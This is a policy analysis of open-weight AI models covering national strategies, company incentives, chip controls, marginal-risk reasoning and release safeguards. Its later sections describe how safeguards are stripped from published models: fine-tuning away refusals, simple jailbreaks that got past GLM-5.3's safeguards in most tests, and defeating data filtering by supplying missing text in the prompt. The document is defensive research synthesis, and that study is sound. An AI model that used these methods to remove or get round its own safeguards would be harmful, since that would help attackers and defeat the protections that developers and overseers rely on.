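China has also made openness part of its foreign policy. In July 2025, organisers launched an International Open Source AI Cooperation Initiative at the World AI Conference, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025). At the same conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping put openness first among four proposals for governing AI. That month, 29 countries founded an AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. Caixin Global (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres praised China's open models and called for affordable computing power.

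On 4 November 2026 the World Internet Conference, which is based in China, released a global action initiative on open AI at its summit in Wuzhen. The initiative contains 18 proposals on development, safety, governance and shared benefits, according to Tang Tao of Xinhua (2026). Its rationale is that only a few countries and companies have the computing power, data and skilled people to develop large models, which could create a new digital divide. According to a summary by CCTV News (2026), it therefore calls on countries to pool computing power and good datasets, set up a seed fund for open source and help developing countries adapt open models to local needs.

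These proposals address the right problem, because free weights are of little use to someone who can't run them. But a call to share computers is much easier to agree on than a contract to supply them. Neither CCTV nor Xinhua reports how large the fund will be, who will pay into it or where the shared computers will be. A government that wanted to show progress could publish how many chip hours it had given foreign users and what they had built with them.

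Some of the official statistics on China's open models are also hard to interpret. In July 2026 Xinhua reported more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models, and in November *Economic Daily* (2026) gave the same figure. Alibaba's count for Qwen alone had grown by about 3 billion since April, so the national total was probably out of date by then. Xinhua also credited one unnamed Chinese model with more than 170,000 derivatives. If that model was Qwen, the count was lower than the 200,000 that ModelScope had reported three months earlier. The official figures may well be too low, and these inconsistencies make them a poor basis for measuring growth.

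*Economic Daily* reports that China's national-level open-source AI communities have more than 11 million users and host over 70,000 models. These figures don't show how many users contribute or how many models are in use.

### The American response

*America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, supports open models for practical and strategic reasons. Start-ups can use them without depending on a closed provider, companies and public agencies can use them without sharing sensitive data, and academics need weights and training data for rigorous experiments. The strategic reason is that open models could become global standards in some fields, so the White House wants leading ones "founded on American values".

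The plan leaves the decision to publish with the developer and tries to make open models easier to build and use. Start-ups and academics often have to sign long contracts to get large amounts of computing power, so the government is to help create a market where they can buy it more flexibly. It is also to widen researchers' access to computing through a national programme and encourage small businesses to adopt open models. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to Ai2, the maker of Olmo, for fully open models for science. This funding does more to make models open to scrutiny than most support for open weights, because Ai2 publishes its data and code as well as its weights.

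But the plan also calls for American companies to export complete packages of chips, models and applications to allied countries, and for tighter controls on chip exports to rivals. A country that buys a complete package gets working AI quickly, but it may become more dependent on American suppliers than if it had downloaded a model and chosen its own hardware.

On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model that it presents as an American alternative to Chinese ones. The Rundown AI (2026) reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic, passed 85% but cost ten times as much. If that is the cost per attempt, each solved task costs about an eighth as much with Ergo. This makes Ergo attractive for work that a program can check automatically,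 because failed attempts are cheap and easy to spot.

Ergo faces harder competition from other open models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, did better than Ergo on two coding tests, so a developer who cares only about performance may still choose it. A public agency that has ruled out Chinese suppliers now has Ergo as another option. The strategic argument for open models depends on winning over developers in other countries, and it is too early to tell whether Ergo will do so.

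### Europe's interest in independence

The European Union depends on foreign suppliers for much of its AI, and its strategy documents treat open source partly as a way to reduce that dependence. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (April 2025) concentrates on computing power. It supports a network of "AI factories", where start-ups and researchers can use public supercomputers, and aims to raise €20 billion for up to five much larger "gigafactories". The *Apply AI Strategy* (October 2025) encourages buyers, especially public bodies, to choose European products, with a focus on open-source AI.

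The EU also pays for open models directly. OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 universities, companies and computing centres, began work in 2025 on open models for all the EU's official languages, with a budget of €37.4 million. Public money makes sense because companies have little commercial reason to serve speakers of Maltese or Irish well. But the budget is small next to the €20 billion for gigafactories. Giving a team computing time also doesn't ensure that it will publish the results, so the Commission could require publication in return for some of the time.

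Mistral, a private French company and Europe's best-known open-weight developer, released the weights of Large 4 in late October 2026. The model has about a trillion parameters, according to The Next Web (2026). It gives European organisations a European-made model they can run themselves, though most will still use American chips.

Buying European can also conflict with faster adoption. Suppose a town council wants to summarise planning applications, and a free Chinese or American model does this better than any European one. The council could run the foreign model on its own machines without sending data abroad, so it would already have much of the independence it needs. If it had to choose a weaker European model, its staff would get less help, but the European developer would gain a customer and might later afford to build a better model. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much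 worse the European model is and whether the developer would survive without public buyers.

### Why companies publish weights, and why they stop

Governments can encourage openness, but companies own most of the best open-weight models and decide whether to publish the next ones. Fu Qiang, who works on Kimi, told CCTV that Moonshot publishes its models to show its technical progress and to help the whole open-source field advance. Fu Hongyu of Alibaba's research institute says that Alibaba opens its whole range of AI technology so that developers can get models, help with running them and good-value computing power, according to *Science and Technology Daily* (2026). Alibaba sells computing power, so a free model can bring it paying customers.

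Publishing a model's weights can increase a company's revenue if it also rents out computers. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a company earns $100 million a year by selling access to a closed model. After it publishes the weights, total spending on the model doubles to $200 million, but other hosts take 70% of that, so the company's own sales fall to $60 million. If it also earns $50 million by renting computers to those hosts, its revenue is $110 million, which is $10 million more than before. A company without a cloud business would earn $40 million less than before.

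A company that publishes its weights can use the licence to restrict commercial use, as Moonshot did with K3, which makes it harder for rivals to profit from its work. Some developers sell their strongest model as a closed product and publish an older or smaller one to keep outsiders interested, which CCTV calls "walking on two legs".

In November 2026 Alibaba seemed to be moving that way. Its chairman, Joseph Tsai, had told the Wuzhen summit that AI can become widespread only through open source, *Economic Daily* reported. But in mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, according to *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (Bloomberg, 2026). Alibaba says the model rivals the best American ones. It may still publish the weights. It launched Qwen 3.8-Max in August before releasing that model's weights, so a delay of a few weeks is weak evidence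 that it will withhold these.

Chinese companies still publish strong models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 12 days after launching the model, and that a month later the model led the open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. One closed release and one open one in the same month don't establish a trend. If Alibaba withheld its next two or three flagships as well, that would be stronger evidence.

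Rewards based on the number of open projects would do little to prevent such a change. Alibaba has already published more than 470 models, by its own count, and could add dozens of small ones to a city's total while keeping its best model private. Governments that want access to the strongest models would have to reward their release specifically, for example by giving a developer computing time on condition that it publishes the weights within six months. Shanghai could try this, since it already plans to offer computing vouchers and to promote projects that make their first release on an open-source platform.

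### What chip controls do to open models

American chip controls bring two of the aims into conflict. The controls are meant to slow China's progress in AI, but Chinese developers supply many of the open models that researchers and small companies use around the world, including in the United States.

Chinese laboratories have got around limits on chip imports by renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The Business Times (2026) reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it completely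 loses access to chips rented overseas.

That estimate comes from unnamed sources and describes the worst case. The government may grant some licences, and Moonshot could train on Chinese chips or find more efficient methods. But the direction of the estimate is believable, because a large training run needs thousands of chips at once and a company has to train a model before publishing it.

A shortage of chips could also make a company more willing to publish the models it trains. According to CCTV, demand came close to the limit of Moonshot's computing capacity within 48 hours of K3's launch in July, and the company stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less when other hosts serve them with its models. Chip controls might therefore lead to fewer Chinese models without making the remaining ones less open.

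Fewer Chinese releases would also slow down people the United States has no wish to hinder. A developer like Mwebaze could keep using the current Qwen, but would wait longer for a version that handled local languages better, unless an American or European model did so first. Ergo and similar models therefore matter to Washington for policy reasons as well as for commercial competition with Qwen and Kimi. If they are good enough, the United States can restrict China's access to chips without leaving the rest of the world short of open models.

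## What publishing model weights does to risk

Criminals can also use the open models that governments promote, and a developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights. Whether publishing a model makes people less safe depends on what attackers could already do without it and on what everyone else gains from having it.

### What the developer loses and others gain

A company that offers a model over a network runs it on computers it controls or rents, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model on machines the developer can't monitor.

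| | Offered over a network | Downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Existing copies keep working, and people can pass them on |
| Monitoring | The developer can check requests for misuse | The developer sees nothing by default |
| Blocking users | The developer can close an account | Nobody needs an account |
| Updates | The developer can move every user to a new version | Each user decides whether to install one |
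| Inspection | Outsiders usually see only the answers | Outsiders can study the weights and internal calculations |
| Private use | Requests go to the developer or its cloud provider | Requests can stay on the user's own machines |
| Independent research | Nobody can repeat an experiment once the developer retires the model | Anyone with a copy can repeat it |
| Repair | Users wait for the developer | Users can fix faults themselves |

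Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards by training it further. Licence terms don't prevent this, because a criminal can ignore them. Limiting who may download the weights doesn't work well either. In 2023, the weights of Meta's first Llama model spread beyond the researchers Meta had approved.

Some control over a published model remains while it is too big for most people to run. Few criminals own enough AI chips to run Kimi K3, so most would have to rent them or use a hosting company, which can watch for misuse and close accounts. This protection is temporary because smaller models catch up. The research group Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from no more than a year earlier.

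A developer who is unsure about a model can keep it private now and publish it later, but can't make it private again after publishing it. Waiting is therefore more valuable when useful information, such as the results of a security test, is likely to arrive soon. But it also delays people who would have used the model well.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the difference that a release makes:

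marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. If fraudsters would steal $10 million with existing tools and $11 million with a new model also available, releasing the model adds $1 million of harm, which is its marginal risk. This is true even if they use the new model in thefts worth $6 million, because most of those thefts would have happened anyway. Marginal risk can also be negative, if a release helps defenders more than attackers.

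Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made this idea central to the debate. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People already commit fraud, hack computers and spread disinformation without open models, so a release matters for what it adds.
2. What it adds depends on existing defences. A model that writes fraudulent emails adds little if spam filters catch them.
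3. Defences also adapt, sometimes with the help of the same models.
4. To show that a release increases risk, a study therefore has to identify the attackers and their methods, describe the existing risk and defences, give evidence of added risk, consider new defences, and state its assumptions.
5. Of seven studies of different kinds of misuse, six did not fully cover these points.
6. Research had therefore not established how much risk open models added in most of these areas.

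This conclusion is about the evidence, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the incomplete studies could still be right. When they applied their method to two cases, they judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. They also point out that the method doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen dangers.

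Fu, Jia and Peng, writing in the Chinese journal *E-Government* in February 2026, start from the position that open-source AI has produced no "incremental risk" and argue that its value lies in making the technology accessible. They think regulators should base their rules on incremental risk instead of treating open-source AI as a separate, unchanging thing to control.

It is easier to defend the claim that nobody has shown much added risk than the claim that there is none. The fake images, which Kapoor and colleagues had described two years earlier, are enough to refute the stronger claim. But the proposed rule doesn't depend on there being no added risk. A regulator who looked only at added risk could leave most releases alone and still be strict with one that gave attackers something new.

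### Ten small steps

Judging each release by the risk it adds can hide a large total increase. Suppose the risk of some disaster is 5% and ten releases each add 2 percentage points, bringing it to 25%. A rule that allowed any release adding less than 3 points would approve all ten. Before the tenth release, the risk is already 23%, so another 2 points look minor.

The problem gets worse if developers expect one another to publish. For example, two companies might be about to release equally capable models, either of which would add 2 points of risk on its own. Once one model is out, the other adds nothing, so each company can say its own release makes no difference as long as its rival goes ahead. Leave-one-out has the same flaw when two datasets are duplicates.

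The simple sum may overstate the risk, because defences can improve between releases. If they remove a tenth of the existing risk before each release adds 2 percentage points, the total after ten releases is just under 15%, still about three times the starting level. The sum could also be too high if the tenth similar model adds much less risk than the first.

A regulator could account for risk that accumulates across releases by measuring against a fixed date, such as the start of 2024, as well as against the previous release. Kapoor and colleagues' method allows this because they accept that an analyst can choose other baselines. But using a fixed baseline alone would be unfair to the tenth developer to release a model, who would be held responsible for risk that nine others had created. A fixed baseline is better suited to deciding when society needs stronger defences.

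### How far open models trail closed ones

If an equally capable closed model is already for sale, an open release mainly adds cheaper access without the developer's controls. If the open model is more capable, attackers also gain abilities they couldn't get before. So far, the best open models have usually been less capable than the best closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as a given open model on an index of general ability and the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release in November 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December. Earlier releases show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95.

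Most other estimates are longer. Epoch AI compares average scores on its general index. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Two more estimates cover only hacking: AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October.

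| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private tests | 8–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking by GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
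| Barry | Hacking by GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The difference between public and private tests suggests that some open models do better on familiar questions than on new ones. If so, the general estimates of two to four months are probably too short. For misuse, the figures for hacking matter more than those for general ability.

AISI found a narrower gap between open and closed models than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, it got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the results don't show how either model would do against a well-protected company.

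A model's price matters as well as its skill. AISI put the cost of one long attempt at about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. The DeepSeek model didn't get as far through the network, but an attacker who is willing to break into any company may not need it to get further.

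None of these comparisons includes closed models that developers keep to themselves. Leaving them out makes little difference to attackers, who can't use them, but it does affect defenders. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which people with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before similar abilities become freely available. Anthropic used the time this way in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview mainly to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By late August anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Anthropic considers about as strong as Mythos Preview at building attacks. Four months is long enough to find many flaws, but a hospital with old equipment may need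 much longer to fix them.

### Cyberattacks with open models

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find software flaws automatically. The evidence on hacking has since changed a great deal. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. As late as 22 September, Martin (2026) had written in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that no such rise had yet appeared.

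The attackers use software that security testers wrote to find weaknesses in their clients' systems. They combine it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The resellers sell unauthorised access to models over a network. The NCSC says that all the weaknesses involved were already known and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. Martin, in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), quotes the agency as saying that the tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". The attacks have nonetheless become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

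AI can add to the harm by making familiar kinds of attack more common, even if it enables no new ones. But the NCSC's warning doesn't show how much of the rise is due to open models. If attackers used open models in 100 attacks, but would have carried out 70 of those with resold access to closed models instead, open models would have added 30 attacks. A closed developer can at least shut down a reseller's accounts when it finds them.

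Harm is also hard to attribute to a particular release. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that many attackers do well enough with older open models such as DeepSeek's, because the software around the model provides much of the capability they need. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an AI agent with very simple instructions gained access within 90 minutes. Assessors could not have tested an older model at release with attack software that didn't exist yet. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a comparison at release doesn't establish how much harm will follow, and proposes new assessments when circumstances change.

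GLM-5.3 has caused the sharpest dispute. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. They conclude that the release significantly increases what malicious hackers can do. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models, but an American government testing centre also found GLM-5.3 highly capable at hacking. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that, in Epoch AI's experiments, the model could turn published security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 before users received the updates.

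Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, pointed out in October that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. This is fair evidence against predictions of an immediate disaster. It is weaker evidence that the model is harmless, because victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, and attackers who run it on their own machines leave no records with the developer. The NCSC's warning came seven weeks later, though it was about open models in general.

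Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion that the marginal risk is low no longer holds for hacking. It needs revising because they based it partly on the stated assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

### Biological weapons and fake images

The evidence on biological weapons is much less settled. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for an attack. Today's models are far stronger, so those results are a poor guide to a release in 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

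An evaluation that fails to rule out a dangerous ability has not shown that the model has it. But if an open model does have the ability, users could remove the safeguards against its misuse. To estimate the marginal risk, researchers could give similar groups of novices the same harmless laboratory tasks and let one group use an open model, another a closed model with safeguards, and a third only a search engine. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that most evaluations still lack such systematic comparisons. Even a clear difference between the groups might overstate the danger, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

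Fake sexual images are the clearest case of harm from open models. Before open image generators, people made such images with Photoshop and simpler AI tools, and one automated service on Telegram had produced more than 100,000 by 2020. The open generators made it much easier for people without technical skills to target a particular person. Kapoor and colleagues cite several cases that clearly harmed the victims. Many of these models run on an ordinary laptop or phone, so withdrawing them would achieve little. It is more practical to remove the images, and the model versions built specifically to make them, from the sites that distribute them.

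### Safety benefits of open weights

Some safety research requires access to a model's weights, including, according to AISI, some of its own Model Transparency team's work. To find out how a model arrives at an answer, a researcher may need to read the numbers it computes along the way, change some of them and see what happens. Services that offer models over a network rarely allow this. Kapoor and colleagues add that developers of closed models regularly retire them, so other researchers can't check earlier results, and that safety filters can make some studies impossible.

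This is a good argument for having capable open models, but it doesn't require every developer to publish its strongest one. Researchers can learn a lot from a smaller model, and a company could give them private access to a larger one. With private access, though, the company chooses who may examine its product.

Defenders use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a security evaluation in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions of others. Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous capabilities, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

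The NCSC's Dave Chismon also thinks that attackers can currently use AI more freely than defenders can. This is plausible, because a criminal loses very little when an attack fails, while a faulty automatic repair could shut down a hospital's systems. Still, a small company that can't get into a restricted programme like Anthropic's may have no better tool than an open model.

Open weights can also make people less dependent on a few firms. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Mozilla campaigns for open technology and chose favourable examples, but anyone with a poor connection or an unreliable supplier benefits from a model they can run themselves.

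Kapoor and colleagues also see a safety benefit in the variety of models that openness allows. If thousands of services rely on one model, a single flaw can affect them all, whereas customised models may fail in different ways. How much variety openness brings is uncertain, since downloads are concentrated on a few models and a fine-tuned copy can retain the flaws of the original.

### Facts and values

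Better data could settle several of these disputes. Security agencies could record how often attackers use open models and what they switch to when one isn't available. Researchers could measure whether organisations with open models fix flaws faster than criminals exploit them, which would test Delangue's claim against Papadatos's.

People can agree on the facts and still disagree about a release. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $100 million but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50 billion in harm. The expected harm is $50 million, so someone who compares expected values would publish it. Someone else might refuse because the victims never agreed to the gamble and nobody could compensate them. If the two disagreed about the probability instead, evidence would help a great deal, because the expected harm is $5 million at 1 in 10,000 and $500 million at 1 in 100.

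People with different values also disagree about who should set limits on what models may do. Kapoor and colleagues count it as a benefit that open models let more people decide what behaviour is acceptable. Someone who wants a small number of accountable companies to enforce strict limits would see this as a drawback.

People also differ over who has to prove their case. When research can't show whether a release adds risk, supporters of openness tend to conclude that the developer may publish, while critics tend to conclude that it should wait. Because nobody can undo a release, it makes sense to ask for more evidence beforehand when the possible harm is very large. Much less evidence is needed for a small model that only does what people can already do with existing downloads.

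## Safeguards and release procedures for open models

A developer can make an open model safer at every step from choosing the training data to setting the release date, but few protections last once other people have the weights. Companies that host a model often run separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers, but someone who downloads the model can leave these out. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people have fine-tuned thousands of open language models to undo such safeguards, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make safeguards harder to remove.

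### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Data filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject before training, so that the model never learns it. Safety training often only hides a model's knowledge, and an attacker can recover hidden knowledge more easily than teach the model something new.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch. Their test questions covered biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer got 46% of these four-choice questions right, so they set aside the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filter had two steps:

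1. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist. About 91% of the documents had too few of them to need a closer look.
2. A small language model, trained partly on documents that experts had labelled, classified the rest as safe or dangerous.

The strictest version skipped the second step and removed every document that matched the blocklist, about 8–9% of the total. Even with the second step, filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on the dangerous subject and about as well on unrelated subjects.

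The team then attacked the models by training them on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, while earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also taught the filtered models nothing dangerous, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of dangerous text.

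Filtering failed when O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions they wrote, each supplied with a passage containing the answer. An AI agent with a search tool can find such passages itself. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented the filtered models from using the supplied passages, but no combination of defences resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can already find the right passage may not gain much from the model.

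Ten thousand steps are also cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of one such attack at about $50, which is all an attacker who already has suitable training text would need to spend. Getting that text may be a bigger obstacle. The makers of the biology test and similar tests spent more than $200,000 on the questions and documents, and O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble a good collection.

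Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Larger models normally predict the effects of mutations better. With the filter, this improvement was only about a third as large for viral proteins but nearly unchanged for others, so filtering became more effective as the models grew. But fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for about $80 or less, even in the largest model.

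Filtering seems to work best against precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. It has worked poorly against general tendencies, such as writing abusive text. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

### The hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro

While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at hacking, although nobody was trying to teach it to attack. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in a later stage, in which the model is rewarded for completing tasks. For the open release, Moonshot removed both but kept the general coding tasks, according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

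The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's results for other models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
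| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data cuts | 90.5% |

The new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points, and the cuts removed 9.5 of those, or about a sixth. But the cuts also doubled the share of tasks that the model failed. They put K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's model instead of above it, so on this test the release added less to what attackers could already download. Even so, a company can truthfully report that it reduced a model's hacking skills and still publish a model that is much better at hacking than its last one. A developer that reports the effect of a filter should therefore also report the final score.

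There are two likely reasons why the cuts did so little. The first is that they came too late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with more training on top, so the cuts could not remove anything K3 had already learned, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start. The second is that breaking into a program takes skill in reading code, finding mistakes and persisting through a long task, and ordinary programming work teaches all of these. If the second reason matters more, filtering will become less effective as general ability rises. To find out which matters more, researchers could train two smaller coding models from scratch, one of them without security material.

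An outside test suggests that the released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is still dangerous. On 8 December, the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, so the testers didn't need to remove any safeguards. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

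Moonshot justifies the release by saying K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Mythos 5 dates from June, about five months before K3.1 Pro's weights came out. But Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5 and blocks dangerous requests, so its existence doesn't mean ordinary criminals already had the same abilities.

### Training that is harder to undo

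Developers can also try to make the weights resist tampering. Some methods train a finished model to process dangerous material badly. Others simulate an attack during training by disturbing the model's internal calculations to bring out the unwanted behaviour, then train the model to behave safely anyway. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed such work in 2025 and found that attackers could consistently undo these methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

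More recent research intervenes earlier, during initial training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text, and trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make each model match one trained on the unfiltered text.

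| Method, largest model | Medical text needed (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual words | 0.23 million |
| DETER | 2.09 million |

Overcoming DETER took about 20 times as much fine-tuning as overcoming filtering alone. The ratio was only 3 in the smallest model, so the method may work even better in larger ones. But the fine-tuning required, 2.09 million tokens, is about as much text as 15 or 20 books, and roughly 0.01% of the amount used in the model's main training. On medical questions, DETER's advantage over word-level filtering had disappeared by the end of the longest attack.

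Performance on general text hardly changed, but the model became worse at biology, which overlaps with medicine. A developer who suppressed knowledge of dangerous viruses this way might also make the model less useful to vaccine researchers. Kimi K3 has about 2,700 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment, and nobody has reported trying DETER near that scale.

### Testing the worst version before release

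Attackers can change an open model, so testing only the version the developer plans to publish can badly understate the danger. OpenAI's researchers therefore made the most dangerous versions of gpt-oss they could before its release (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker with expert skills and millions of dollars of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

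The team first trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to stop refusing. This cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on 264 hacking puzzles. They compared these versions with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) in biology, and with OpenAI's closed model o3 in both biology and hacking.

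OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions that guided the decision:

- **Could an attacker raise the model to "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking?** In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach this level. It scored below o3 on most of the company's own tests, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High".
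- **Would the release significantly advance what open models can do in biology?** OpenAI decided that it would not, because on most tests another open model already scored about as well.

The team didn't fine-tune the other open models for biology, so the second comparison was harder on gpt-oss, which makes the conclusion more convincing. However, Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model than they did.

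Special training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded on simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, and newer models and better agent software have since reduced these weaknesses. A worst-case result therefore goes out of date, and developers should repeat the test when much better attack tools appear.

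The study also suggests that partial filtering may not be enough. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction. Half of a large collection may still contain nearly all the important facts, because documents often repeat one another.

OpenAI's comparison with open models is a better guide to added risk than Moonshot's comparison with closed ones, because anyone can already use open models without supervision. But Wallace and colleagues warn that such comparisons alone can miss risk that builds up over a series of releases.

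### Publishing in stages

A developer that offers a model over a network before release can watch how people misuse it, let outsiders test it, and still decide not to publish the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 this way on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes found K3 significantly worse at hacking than the most recent leading models.

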